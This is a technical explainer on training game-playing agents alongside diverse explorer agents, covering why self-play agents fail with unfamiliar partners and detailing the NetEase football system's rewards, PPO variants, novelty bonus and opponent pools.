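# Training a game-playing agent alongside diverse explorer agents, and whether it then copes with unfamiliar partners

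## Why agents trained against themselves fail with strangers

Training with explorer agents is a technique in multi-agent reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which several programs learn by acting in the same environment. The designer wants one program, the main agent, to play a game well with people or programs it has never met. The designer trains it alongside other agents, called explorers, which have different inputs, rewards or learning algorithms, so that the main agent meets more ways of playing than its own. The clearest example is Diversity is Strength, a football system from 2023. The technique responds to a known weakness of the usual method, in which an agent trains by playing against copies of itself.

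A reinforcement-learning agent observes the state of a game, chooses an action and receives a numerical reward. Its policy is the rule, here usually a neural network, that turns observations into actions. In *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024), the aim is to find the policy with the highest expected return. The return is the discounted sum of future rewards, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes distant rewards count for less. A training run starts from random network weights and adjusts them over many games to make actions that led to high returns more likely. Two runs of identical code can end in different policies because each has its own random seed, the number that fixes the starting weights and the chance events of training.

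In self-play, an agent learns a multiplayer game by playing with a copy of itself. The copy takes no extra work to obtain and always matches the agent's skill, so the task gets harder as the agent improves. Samvelyan counts self-play among the key techniques behind superhuman chess and Go. But the agent meets no other co-player during training. The resulting problems depend on whether the co-player is an opponent, who gains what the agent loses, or a partner, who shares the agent's reward.

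### Opponents: going round in a circle

Suppose an agent plays rock-paper-scissors against a copy of itself, scoring +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. If it starts by always playing rock, so does its copy, and the agent raises its return most by switching to paper. The copy then plays paper too, so the best change is to scissors, and after that back to rock. Each version beats the one before it in every game, which would look like steady progress to anyone who watched only the current match. But the fourth version is the same as the first, and it loses every game to the second. Real training shifts probabilities in small steps instead of switching outright, but it still pushes the agent from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock.

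*Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019) traces the fault to an assumption of transitivity, which is that an agent that beats the latest version also beats all the earlier ones. This assumption fails completely in a fully cyclic game, where, as *A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework* (2020) points out, any gain against one agent comes with a loss against others, so no single agent improves overall. Most games that people care about are not fully cyclic. In chess the stronger player usually wins, which probably partly explains why self-play worked there. Even so, *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) counted three-way cycles among chess strategies, using games that people had played on two online servers. A common remedy is to store old versions and keep playing them, so that an agent that drifts back to an old strategy still meets opponents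 that beat it.

### Partners: settling on one convention

Now suppose the two players share a reward. They walk towards each other in a corridor, and each steps left or right. If both choose left or both choose right, they pass and score 1. Otherwise they collide and score 0.

An untrained agent steps left or right roughly at random. Suppose that, by luck, slightly more of its early successes come from going left. Training then makes it go left more often. Its partner is a copy with the same network, so the partner also goes left more often, which makes going left even more likely to succeed. By the end of the run, both players always go left and score 1. Another run with a different seed ends, through the same process, with both players always going right and scoring 1. Each pair has learned a convention, which is one of several equally good ways to coordinate that works only if both partners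 follow it.

If half of all runs end on each side, pairing players from separate runs in the corridor gives four equally likely combinations (left-left, left-right, right-left, right-right), which score 1, 0, 0 and 1. The average is 0.5, but each pairing either works perfectly or fails every time. Nothing in either agent's training would have indicated that they could fail together.

The drop can be much larger in a more complex game. Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and share information through a limited number of hints. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, trained twelve Hanabi agents with the same self-play method, varying only the seed and the network architecture. The agents averaged 23.97 points out of 25 with their own training partners, but only 2.52 when paired with each other. In one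 case, an agent hinted at the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", and its new partner responded by playing its second card.

Agents trained against themselves have more trouble with strangers when a task allows more possible conventions. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) used a task in which four agents must reach four different destinations, which they can divide among themselves in 24 ways. Plain self-play agents scored 990 with partners from their own training run and 77 with partners from other runs. In an earlier study with fewer agents, *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?*, Matiisen, Labash and colleagues (2018) trained three agents to cover three landmarks. In one run, the third agent took the third landmark in 99% of the successful episodes. The researchers then replaced its two partners with scripted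 agents that each went to a fixed landmark. The team covered all three landmarks in 78% of episodes when the scripted agents left the third landmark free, but in only 2% when they left the second one free.

An agent can fail with a stranger even when their conventions don't clash. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) studied Overcooked, a game often used in this research, in which two agents cook and deliver dishes in a small kitchen. They suspected that a stranger's slightly different timing or route leads the agent into positions it has never seen. They kept every agent in pure self-play but started its episodes from positions that had come up when agents from different runs played together. Agents from different runs never trained together, so they could not form a shared convention. The difference between scores with copies and scores with strangers fell from 61 points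 to 8 in the kitchen layout called Forced Coordination, but only from 118 to 71 in Coordination Ring. Their conclusion that poor coverage of positions explains most of the problem therefore fits some kitchens better than others. The finding suggests that a varied explorer might help the main agent just by leading it into unfamiliar positions, without teaching it any new convention.

The size of the failure also depends on ordinary training settings. In *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) varied the entropy bonus, which rewards an agent for keeping its choices random while it learns. They proved that, under idealised training and with policies stored as simple tables, a large enough bonus leads every run to the same policy. In Hanabi, a fairly high bonus brought scores with other runs almost level with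 self-play scores, and higher than those of any earlier specialised method. But in Yokai, another cooperative game, a bonus strong enough to make the runs converge left them playing extremely badly. Self-play results can also differ widely between studies. In Forced Coordination, both Kang's and Gessler's self-play agents scored about 200 with copies of themselves, but with other runs Kang's scored 10 and Gessler's 138. It is unclear whether the entropy bonus accounts for that difference. A claim that a new method beats self-play is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how carefully the experimenters tuned the self-play.

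### Why an opponent is not a partner

A player can escape the cycle in rock-paper-scissors by playing each move a third of the time. Against an opponent who always plays rock, this earns an average of ⅓ × 0 + ⅓ × 1 + ⅓ × (−1) = 0, and the average is the same against paper, scissors or any mixture. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every finite two-player zero-sum game (one side's gain is the other's loss) has a strategy that guarantees at least a fixed average payoff against any opponent, so a designer who finds it doesn't need to know who the opponent will be. The strategy won't win as much as possible against a weak opponent, and a trained network only approximates it, but a good approximation should still hold up against strangers.

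The corridor offers nothing comparable. An agent that goes left with probability p scores p with a partner that always goes left and 1 − p with one that always goes right. It can guarantee at most 0.5, by tossing a coin, whereas an agent that knew its partner's habit would score 1. With ten equal options instead of two, as in a lever-pulling game that Hu and colleagues describe, it can guarantee only 0.1. If two designers separately solve a zero-sum game, their agents' strategies are still optimal when the agents play each other. In the corridor, an agent that always goes left and one that always goes right are each optimal with a partner that does the same, but they collide when paired with each other.

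Some cooperative games have a safe choice that self-play agents don't learn to make. In an example from Forkel and colleagues, two players score 2 if both pick action one or both pick action two, and lose 2 if one picks action one and the other picks action two. Picking action three guarantees a score of 1, whatever the partner does. Self-play trains an agent only to score as high as possible with a copy of itself, so the agent learns action one or action two. Self-play agents split evenly between those two actions average 0 when paired with each other at random.

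Success against new opponents is therefore not evidence of success with new partners. The difference is easy to miss in football, which involves both opponents and partners; Samvelyan classes it as a zero-sum game between two teams whose members cooperate. If one designer supplies a whole team, its players can keep their private conventions, so a win over an unfamiliar team is little evidence of how well they would play with other teammates. The corridor problem returns when one of them joins a stranger's team.

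### Scores, averages and ratings

Write J(π, σ) for the expected return when policy π takes the first seat in a two-player game and σ the second: the average return over many episodes, allowing for chance in the game and in the policies. A training run in a cooperative game produces a pair of policies, A = (A₁, A₂), one for each seat. Its self-play score is

SP(A) = J(A₁, A₂).

The cross-play score of two separate runs A and B swaps the partners and averages over the two ways of seating them. In the notation of Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, it is

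XP(A, B) = ½ [J(A₁, B₂) + J(B₁, A₂)].

With more than two runs, researchers average the cross-play score over all pairs of different runs. The gap is the average self-play score minus the average cross-play score. In the corridor, the self-play score is 1 and the cross-play score is 0.5, so the gap is 0.5. A small gap alone doesn't show that an agent plays well with strangers, since an agent that plays badly with everybody has one too. In Kang and colleagues' Forced Coordination results, the scores of a method that trains on a deliberately varied population differed by only 5 points, but they were just 38 in self-play and 43 in cross-play.

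Cross-play averages also need many runs, because scores tend to cluster at a few levels, as in the corridor, and a handful of runs can miss a cluster. If every run plays every other, one weak run also lowers the scores of many pairings. Wolski and colleagues therefore estimated their error margins from pairings in which each run appears only once per comparison.

A designer who cares about strangers in general can fix a set E of unseen co-players and average J(π, σ) over every σ in E. *Minimum Coverage Sets for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents* (Rahman, Cui and Stone, 2024) defines robustness this way. The worst-case score, which is the lowest J(π, σ) for any σ in E, is stricter, and the two can differ widely. The landmark agent that succeeded in 78% of episodes with one pair of scripted partners succeeded in only 5% and 2% with the other two pairs, for an average of 28% and a worst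 case of 2%. The worst case depends heavily on what E contains. It is a reasonable measure when the co-players are opponents, and researchers approach it by training an exploiter, an agent trained only to beat the one under test. When the co-players are partners, E has to exclude saboteurs, because a partner that is trying to fail can ruin any agent's score and make the measure uninformative.

For competitive games, researchers often report an Elo rating, the system familiar from chess. If players A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the system predicts that A's average result, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½, will be

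1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

The predicted score is 0.5 for players with equal ratings and about 0.91 for a player rated 400 points higher than the opponent. After each game, a player's rating changes in proportion to the actual score minus the predicted score.

A single rating per player, such as Elo, can describe a game only if the players can be ranked in order, and *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that non-transitive games have no such order. If always-rock, always-paper and always-scissors play each other equally often, they end with roughly equal ratings. These ratings imply an even match between rock and paper, although paper wins every time. Ratings also depend on who is in the pool. Against eight scissors players, one rock and one paper, a newcomer who plays rock scores 85% and one who plays paper scores 15%, so rock gets a much higher rating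 even though paper still beats it in every game. An Elo rating therefore doesn't show a player's worst matchup or the mix of opponents it faced. Elo also requires a winner and a loser, so it doesn't apply to partners at all.

### How strange is the stranger?

"Unseen" covers very different tests. Five are in common use, and they run roughly from mild to severe.

The mildest test pairs an agent with one trained by the same method from a different random seed. It is easy to run, and Hu and colleagues defended it on the ground that agents that can't coordinate with another run of their own method are unlikely to coordinate with anyone else, let alone people. The test is therefore good for rejecting methods, but passing it is only weak evidence that a method works with unfamiliar partners. It is still the standard, and *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) uses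 runs that differ only in their seed. Zero-shot coordination means cooperating with an unseen partner without any practice together. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) explains that the original form requires success only with partners who reason from the same minimal assumptions. Two teams who program the same method independently might produce agents that differ by more than a seed. Wolski and colleagues tested whether this matters for Other-Play, a method that relabels the game at random for each player so that arbitrary conventions stop paying off. Of 22 versions of the code, they kept the 11 that played competently. Agents averaged 4.89 with partners from the same version and 4.85 with partners from other versions, so the details of the code made no visible difference, at least for this method in the one game tested.

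Agents from one training framework cooperate well with unseen partners from that framework but poorly with partners from others, according to *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023). Kang and colleagues saw the same in Overcooked, where agents from most earlier methods performed much worse when paired with another method's agents. *Symmetry-Breaking Augmentations for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2024) observes that agents trained to avoid conventions fail with partners who rely on them.

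A learned partner has at least been trained to score well in the same game, whereas a scripted partner may not have been and can act stubbornly, wastefully or oddly. Scripted partners are therefore considered a harder test, though how hard depends on the script. Matiisen and colleagues' fixed-spot agents were very poor partners when they left the wrong landmark free, but when they left the right one free, the trained agent did better with them (78%) than trained teams did among themselves (48%).

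Human proxies, models trained to imitate recorded human play, pick up habits that no reward function produced, but they copy common habits better than rare ones. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026) measured conventions in Hanabi by comparing how often card plays fail with how often they would fail if hints carried only their literal content. A proxy trained on 1,700 human games used the most common convention fully, and its plays failed 60 percentage points less often than predicted. Skilled people also use a rarer trick, hinting at one card to get the partner to play a different one. On those plays, people failed about 40 to 61 points less often than predicted, depending on the kind of hint and the collection of games, while the proxy did no better than the prediction. This may be partly because the proxy's partner in the test was a trained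 agent that makes little use of the trick. Proxies trained on far more games may also retain more of the rare conventions. But an agent that does well with a proxy may never have encountered the conventions that make people hard to play with.

People are the hardest test, because they adapt to the agent during the game. Results from easier tests can be a very poor guide to how an agent will do with people. The self-play agent that Hu and colleagues gave to human Hanabi players scored 23.99 with its own partner and 20.99 with agents trained from other seeds, but only 9.15 with people. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) notes that few researchers check whether methods rank the same with humans as in cross-play, and announces a 100-person study to do so.

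## How the main agent and its explorers differ

In *Diversity is Strength*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) describe a football system they built at the Chinese games company NetEase. The system won both tracks of a 2022 AI football competition. Football agents have improved since then, but it is still the best example of explorer training because it varies inputs, rewards and learning algorithms side by side.

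The system trains three kinds of agent at the same time. The main agent's settings stay almost unchanged during training. A policy explorer uses the main agent's learning algorithm but has different inputs, rewards or settings, while a method explorer uses a different learning algorithm. Model pools store frozen earlier versions of all three kinds, which serve as training opponents.

The game is Google Research Football, an open-source simulator with five-a-side and eleven-a-side matches. Each agent controls every player on its side, apart from the goalkeeper in five-a-side. Explorers in this system therefore play only against the main agent, so the main agent's players can keep their private conventions.

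At each step, the agent picks one of 19 actions for each player, such as running in one of eight directions, passing, shooting or sliding into a tackle. It bases the choice on 214 numbers in five-a-side and 370 in eleven-a-side, which describe the match, including the positions and speeds of the ball and players, the score and the time left. A five-a-side match lasts 3,000 steps, according to *Complex Instruction Following with Diverse Style Policies in Football Games* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2026).

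### The main agent's rewards

An agent rewarded only for winning would receive one number after 3,000 steps, with little indication of which actions had helped. Sun and colleagues therefore added rewards for events during the match.

| Event | Reward | Which agents receive it |
|---|---|---|
| Winning / losing the match | +2 / −2 | All |
| Scoring / conceding a goal | +1 / −1 | All |
| Gaining / losing possession | +0.2 / −0.2 | All |
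| Ball out of bounds | −0.001 | Optional |
| Holding the ball | +0.0003 | Optional |
| Secondary attack (meant to improve passing) | +0.1 | Optional |
| Successful sliding tackle | +0.1 | Optional |

The main agent receives only the large rewards, because the designers expected that adding more hand-made rewards would narrow its play. For the same reason, they did not forbid any actions. A ban on shooting from its own half, for example, would stop the agent from using a shot to clear the ball.

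Ignoring possession rewards and discounting, a 1–0 win earns 1 + 2 = 3 and a 4–0 win earns 6, so the goal that decides a match is worth more than later goals. Possession rewards can't accumulate as goal rewards do, because a team has to lose the ball before it can win it back. The gains and losses of 0.2 therefore largely cancel out over a match, and an agent can't gain by repeatedly giving the ball away and recovering it.

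With a discount factor of 0.9995, a goal 1,000 steps ahead still counts for 61% of its value, compared with about 0.004% at a factor of 0.99. The agent can therefore learn to build an attack slowly.

Because the main agent's rewards are fixed, its older and newer versions are all trained toward the same goal, which makes its progress easier to follow. However, the weight of its entropy bonus, the reward for keeping choices random, falls from 0.01 to 0.001 during training, while the explorers' weight stays at 0.01. The main agent can therefore settle into more definite habits, while the explorers still have an incentive to vary their play. Some of the difference between them may come from this setting alone.

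### How PPO changes a policy

The main agent learns with a version of proximal policy optimization (PPO). Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced PPO in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* as a simple way to keep a policy from changing too much at once. It is still a standard point of comparison. For example, *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) starts from PPO's formula.

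PPO trains the policy together with a value function V(s), which estimates the return the agent can expect from state s. In the football system, each is a network of six layers, and they share the first three. The value function provides a yardstick for judging actions. After each step, the training program computes

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s),

where r is the reward for that step, s′ is the next state and γ is the discount factor. Suppose V is 0.20 before a pass and 0.35 after it, and the pass itself earns no reward. Since γ is almost 1, δ is about 0.15, which means that the pass turned out better than the value function had predicted.

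A pass may also lead to a reward several steps later. The program therefore adds up the values of δ from that step onwards, multiplying the value from k steps later by (γλ)^k, with λ = 0.95. The sum is the action's estimated advantage, A. Training should make an action more likely if A is positive and less likely if A is negative.

The difficulty is how far to go. The advantages come from matches that an earlier version of the policy played, and they may be wrong for a policy that plays very differently. PPO measures the change with the ratio

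ρ = π_new(a | s) / π_old(a | s),

which is the probability that the current policy gives to action a in state s, divided by the probability that the policy gave it when the match took place. Training then maximises the average, over a batch of actions, of

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A ).

The clip function leaves ρ unchanged if it lies between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, and otherwise replaces it with the nearer limit. Sun and colleagues set ε to 0.2, so the limits are 0.8 and 1.2.

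Suppose a player shot when the policy gave shooting a probability of 10%, and the advantage was +1. Raising the probability to 12% increases this term from 1 to 1.2. Raising it to 20% gives min(2, 1.2), which is still 1.2, so going above 12% doesn't increase the term any further. If the advantage was −1, lowering the probability to 8% increases the term from −1 to −0.8, and lowering it further leaves the term at −0.8.

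The limits can have a large effect on performance. Schulman and colleagues compared versions of the method on seven simulated robotics tasks, scaling scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. With ε = 0.2, the average score was 0.82. Without any limit, it was −0.39, partly because training on one task produced a policy far worse than the random one it started from.

### What the second clip prevents

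The formula still allows a very large term when the advantage is negative and the action has become much more likely. For example, if the advantage is −1 and the action is now ten times as likely as it was when the agent played it, the term is min(−10, −1.2) = −10. This is deliberate, because a policy that has moved towards a bad action should get a strong correction. Such cases are rare in ordinary PPO because the ratio starts at 1 for every new batch.

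Large probability ratios are more common in large training systems, as Ye, Liu and colleagues (2019) explain in *Mastering Complex Control in MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an agent at Tencent for one-on-one matches in the battle game Honor of Kings. In a system of that size, many processors play matches at once, using copies of the policy that may be out of date by the time the results reach the training program. An action that had a probability of 1% in the old copy may have a probability of 10% in the current policy before the update begins. Its ratio is then 10, so its contribution to the gradient is ten times as large as it would be with a ratio of 1. A few such actions can change the policy a lot in a single update, which PPO was meant to prevent.

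Ye and colleagues' remedy, dual-clip PPO, adds a floor. When A is negative, the term becomes

max( min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A ), cA ),

where c is a constant greater than 1. Sun and colleagues use c = 3, so the term in the example is −3 instead of −10. The formula is flat for ratios above 3, which means that small changes to the network no longer affect the term and the action has no influence on the update. The drawback is that training ignores some actions that really were bad and have become much more likely. It has to wait for more recent matches to correct them.

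The football system needs this protection mainly because of its size. Schulman and colleagues' PPO trains on each batch several times, which makes the ratios drift away from 1. Sun and colleagues use each piece of data only about once, so large ratios should come mostly from out-of-date copies.

### Policy explorers: the same algorithm with different inputs or rewards

Sun and colleagues mainly used three policy explorers, each with one change from the main agent.

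One explorer's input includes information about earlier moments in the match. The main agent receives only the present state, so it must assign the same action probabilities to any two situations that look the same now, however they came about. The explorer can treat them differently. For example, it could respond to a run that an opponent began several steps ago, or to a move that the opponent keeps repeating.

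Another explorer receives the goal difference limited to the range from −3 to 3. The agents rarely fall far behind in training, so a network that receives a difference of −7 has had little training on that value and may behave erratically. With the limit, the explorer receives the same input for a seven-goal deficit as for a three-goal deficit, so it should keep trying to win. The limit also prevents it from learning a special way of playing for very lopsided scores, which is probably a small loss.

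The remaining explorer earns the reward for holding the ball. This is only 0.0003 per step, but unlike the rewards for gaining and losing possession, it keeps adding up. Collected at every step of a five-a-side match, it would total 0.9, almost as much as the reward for a goal. When the explorer loses the ball, it therefore misses out on future rewards as well as taking the usual 0.2 penalty. This should make it take fewer risks, particularly when it is ahead and has little to gain from another attack. Sun and colleagues describe the intended result as a more defensive style when leading.

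They checked some of these expectations by having four agents play 100 matches each against the same opponent and counting ten kinds of behaviour. The comparison left out the explorer with the limited goal difference. The explorer with the possession reward kept the ball longest and passed least, as intended. The one with the history input shot often and made many short passes, but it made fewer long and high passes, took fewer shots from inside the attacking zone and scored less. There is no obvious reason why a history input would lead to that style. The change may have altered the course of training unpredictably, and with one agent of each type it is hard to rule out chance.

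### Overwriting an explorer with the main agent

The system periodically replaces a policy explorer's network with a copy of the main agent's current one. It then continues training the copy using the explorer's own rewards or settings.

Starting an explorer as a copy of the main agent keeps the explorer strong, because the copy has everything the main agent has learned and fine-tuning only has to change its style. A network with random weights would take a long time to become competent, and by then the main agent would have improved further. If an explorer tended to hold the ball but had never learned to protect it, the main agent would learn little from playing it except how to beat a weak team.

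Each replacement reduces diversity because it erases the style the explorer had developed, except in any copies saved in the pools. The new version starts out playing exactly like the main agent. If the main agent has never discovered a way to defend, the copy starts without it too, and a small change in reward may not be enough for the copy to find it. The explorer may still be nearly identical to the main agent after a short period of fine-tuning, and may have fallen behind it after a long one. Policy explorers are therefore good at providing strong variations on the main agent's play, but are less likely to produce entirely different play.

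Sun and colleagues similarly criticize AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for the strategy game StarCraft II. AlphaStar periodically resets two of its three kinds of agent to a network that imitates human players, which they believe limits the variety of strategies. In their own method, the starting point at least changes as the main agent improves.

*Complex Instruction Following*, a later paper by two of the same researchers, trains a single football policy to play in many styles, without a separate network for each. The policy's inputs include ten adjustable numbers, each linked to the reward for a behaviour such as passing, shooting or holding the ball. The training program draws new values before each match, so the policy learns to vary its play with the numbers. When the researchers gradually raised four of the numbers, one at a time, the corresponding behaviour changed smoothly and almost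 in proportion. They built the policy to follow tactical instructions in ordinary language, but a network of this kind could also supply varied opponents.

### Method explorers: a bonus for unfamiliar situations

The method explorers are meant to differ more from the main agent than the policy explorers do. Sun and colleagues describe the overwriting only for policy explorers, so the method explorers presumably develop on their own. One of them combines PPO with random network distillation, a technique Burda, Edwards and colleagues devised in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018). It gives an agent a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states.

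A simple bonus for reaching a state would shrink each time the agent visited it. That works in a small maze, but in football the exact positions and speeds of all the players almost never recur, so nearly every state would look new. Burda and colleagues needed a measure that would also treat a state as familiar if the agent had visited many similar ones.

They used two extra networks. The target network, f, has random weights that never change. It turns each state into a list of numbers that have no particular meaning. The predictor network, f̂, trains on the states that the agent visits and learns to produce the same numbers as the target. The bonus for reaching state s′ is the squared prediction error,

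i = ‖ f̂(s′) − f(s′) ‖².

The predictor's error tends to be large in situations unlike those it trained on. If the agent keeps returning to a situation, the predictor improves there and the bonus shrinks, so the agent has to look elsewhere. Burda and colleagues tested this on images of handwritten digits. They trained a predictor on zeros mixed with one other digit, and its error on new images of the other digit fell as they included more examples of that digit in training.

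The target is deliberately meaningless. Earlier bonuses often rewarded an agent for failing to predict what would happen next, so the agent can get stuck watching random events, such as static on a television, which remain unpredictable however often it sees them. The target always produces the same numbers for the same state, so the predictor can eventually learn its output. This protection should be useful in a football match, where many events depend partly on chance, including the opponent's choice of action.

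In the football system, the explorer has one advantage for the ordinary match rewards, A_match, and another for the novelty bonus, A_novelty. It combines them as

A = 2A_match + 8A_novelty,

and uses the result in the same dual-clip formula as the main agent. The equation in Sun and colleagues' text has a weight only for novelty, but their list of settings gives both. Each advantage has its own value function because the two look different distances ahead. The discount factor is 0.9995 for match rewards but only 0.99 for novelty, so the explorer gives little weight to unfamiliar situations more than a few hundred steps away.

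Burda and colleagues' default weights were 2 for the game's reward and 1 for novelty. The football explorer weights novelty four times as heavily as winning, so its relative weight on novelty is eight times theirs. The two advantages can differ greatly in size, and the novelty bonus fades as training goes on, so the larger weight doesn't make novelty four times as important as winning.

In the 100-match comparison, this explorer did more of each behaviour than the other agents but scored fewer goals than the main agent. This is roughly what one would expect from an agent with an incentive to try things. Burda and colleagues saw something similar in the video game Montezuma's Revenge. Once their agent had collected the rewards it could reliably get, it jumped back and forth over a moving skull, perhaps because such dangerous moments were rare in its experience.

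The technique has limits as a source of new strategies. It raised the average score in Montezuma's Revenge from 2,497 with plain PPO to 8,152, but it brought clear gains in only three of the six difficult games that Burda and colleagues tried. They also found that it helped with short-term decisions, such as whether to touch an object, but not with plans that require giving up immediate rewards for something much later. A football explorer with this bonus is probably more likely to produce odd positions and unusual passing sequences than a new plan for a whole match. The bonus can also be inconsistent. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) addresses this by drawing the target's outputs from a normal distribution instead of keeping them fixed.

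### Method explorers: acting on local information

The other method explorer uses multi-agent PPO, which Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021) explain in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*. Each player's policy uses only what that player can observe, while the value function uses information about the whole game. This is possible because the value function is needed only during training. The extra information should make its predictions more accurate, and so make it clearer which actions actually helped.

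For the multi-agent PPO explorer, Sun and colleagues split their usual input into a local part for the policies and a global part for the value function, and average the PPO objective over all the players. The main agent chooses every action using the full input, so its players can respond to events anywhere on the pitch. Players in the multi-agent PPO team act on only the local part, so the team may coordinate differently. The 100-match comparison did not include this explorer, so there is no direct evidence about its style.

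It isn't clear how much of any difference would come from the algorithm. Yu and colleagues also tested PPO in Google Research Football, on short drills such as three attackers against one defender. Each player's observation in those drills described the whole game state, so the versions with local and global value functions were the same. In Sun and colleagues' system, the contrast with the main agent depends on how they divided the input, and that kind of change usually defines a policy explorer.

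The explorer with the novelty bonus is also a borderline case, since it keeps the main agent's policy-update formula but changes the reward. Both method explorers are variants of PPO, so the system covers a fairly narrow range of algorithms. Whether an algorithm counts as different also depends on which one the main agent uses. For example, *TiZero* (2023), another football system, trains its main agent with a form of multi-agent PPO.

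Soft actor-critic differs more from PPO than multi-agent PPO or PPO with a novelty bonus does. It learns from a large store of old experience, while PPO relies on recent matches, and its objective includes randomness as well as reward. Sun and colleagues compared all four methods by training each from scratch in five-a-side matches against the simulator's built-in team. Multi-agent PPO learned fastest, and PPO with the novelty bonus learned about as fast as plain PPO. Soft actor-critic did not learn to beat the built-in team within the allotted steps, so they dropped it. They chose plain PPO for the main agent because multi-agent PPO and PPO with the novelty bonus needed much more computing.

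Soft actor-critic might have done better with more time or different settings. But Yu and colleagues had similar trouble with QMix, another method that learns from stored experience. Agents trained with QMix scored in about 8% of the three-against-one attacks, compared with 88% for PPO. An explorer has to play well enough to be useful to train against, which can rule out the algorithms that differ most from the main agent's.

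### Practising corners and free kicks

Besides using explorers, Sun and colleagues expose the agent to unfamiliar situations by starting some training episodes in the middle of play, at kick-offs, corners, free kicks and attacks in the penalty area. These episodes last at most 512 steps. The program places the ball and players randomly within set areas, and randomly assigns the agent to attack or defend so that it learns both sides of each situation.

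In one five-a-side scenario, for instance, an attacker faces a single defender. The program puts the attacker, the defender and the ball in separate zones, scatters the other players over the pitch and leaves the goalkeepers in their usual places. An agent that played only full matches might rarely face such a duel, and its result would be only a small part of a long episode.

The scenarios prepare the agent for unfamiliar positions, which Gessler and colleagues found to be part of why agents struggle with new partners in Overcooked. Random starts can cover some of these positions without an explorer. But the designer has to think of each scenario in advance, and the scenario doesn't supply a policy for the opponent. A main agent that has practised thousands of corner kicks against its own defence may still struggle against a team that defends them differently.

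### What the system cost

The project ran for 70 days, from the start of training to the end of the competition, and used 24 Nvidia 2080 Ti GPUs and 9,000 CPU cores. The CPU cores ran the football matches and the tests, while the GPUs trained the networks and held the model pools. If all the hardware ran continuously, the total was about 40,000 GPU-hours and 15 million CPU core-hours.

This is small compared with Ye and colleagues' system for Honor of Kings, which had 600,000 cores and 1,064 graphics processors, but far more than most academic groups have. Yu and colleagues ran their experiments on a desktop machine with one 64-core processor and one graphics card, although their football drills were much shorter than full matches.

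Each of the three roles received a third of the resources, so the main agent had the equivalent of 8 graphics processors and 3,000 cores. The other two-thirds went to explorers, to give the main agent better opposition. With self-play, the main agent could have used all of the computing and played about three times as many matches in the same 70 days. The explorers are therefore worth using only if they improve the main agent more than those extra matches would have.

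## How opponents are stored and chosen

An explorer can improve the main agent only by playing against it. In the football system, the main agent plays either a copy of its current self or a frozen model from one of five pools, never an explorer that is still training. The explorers' influence therefore depends on which of their versions enter the pools and how often the program draws them.

### The five pools

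| Pool | What enters it | Who draws from it |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term | Recent versions; once there are 100, new ones replace old ones | Each role has its own |
| Long-term | One version every 12 hours, which stays for good | Each role has its own |
| Superior | The role's best versions | Each role has its own |
| Different-policy | The best versions of the main agent and the policy explorers | Main agent and policy explorers |
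| Different-method | The best versions of all three roles | All three roles |

The main agent's short-term, long-term and superior pools hold only its own earlier versions. These pools are meant to prevent it from cycling between strategies that beat one another, as in rock-paper-scissors. The main agent faces explorers only from the two shared pools, which also contain its own best versions.

A program called the evaluator selects models for the superior and shared pools. New versions go first to their role's short-term pool. From time to time, the evaluator runs matches between models of the same role, calculates their Elo ratings and promotes the top three. It also adds these three to a list of earlier winners, runs matches among all the models on the list, and keeps the best three. Sun and colleagues picked their final agent from that list by hand, considering style of play, goals and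 possession as well as results.

This procedure keeps incompetent explorers away from the main agent, but it selects only for strength. The three promoted models could be nearly identical versions saved a few hours apart. An unusual version that would cause the main agent trouble but loses to other explorers never gets promoted, because the ratings come only from games within one group. *AlphaExploitem* (2026), a poker system, also deliberately keeps weaker opponents. Its agent trains against a league of rated opponents, a long record of its own past versions, and a set of hand-written weak policies that imitate common human mistakes.

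### The sampling rule

The main agent plays its current self in 60% of games. The program divides the other 40% among the pools according to their size, so pool i receives

0.4 × nᵢ / n_total

of all games, where nᵢ is the number of models in the pool and n_total is the number in all the pools that the agent can use.

Within a pool, the program favours models that the agent finds difficult. If the agent wins a fraction w of its games against a model and draws a fraction d, the model's difficulty is

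h = 1 − w − ½d.

A model's difficulty, h, is its average score against the agent, counting a draw as half a win. A softmax turns the difficulties into probabilities. Each model gets a weight of exp(h / 0.3), and its probability is its weight divided by the sum of the weights in the pool. Lowering the temperature, here 0.3, would concentrate more of the games on the hardest models.

Suppose a pool holds 3 of the 30 stored models. It gets 0.4 × 3/30, or 4%, of all games.

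| Model | Agent's win rate | Draw rate | Difficulty h | Weight | Share of the pool's games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 1.65 | 13% |
| B | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.40 | 3.79 | 30% |
| C | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.60 | 7.39 | 58% |

The agent plays model C more than four times as often as model A, but games against model C make up only about 2.3% of all its games.

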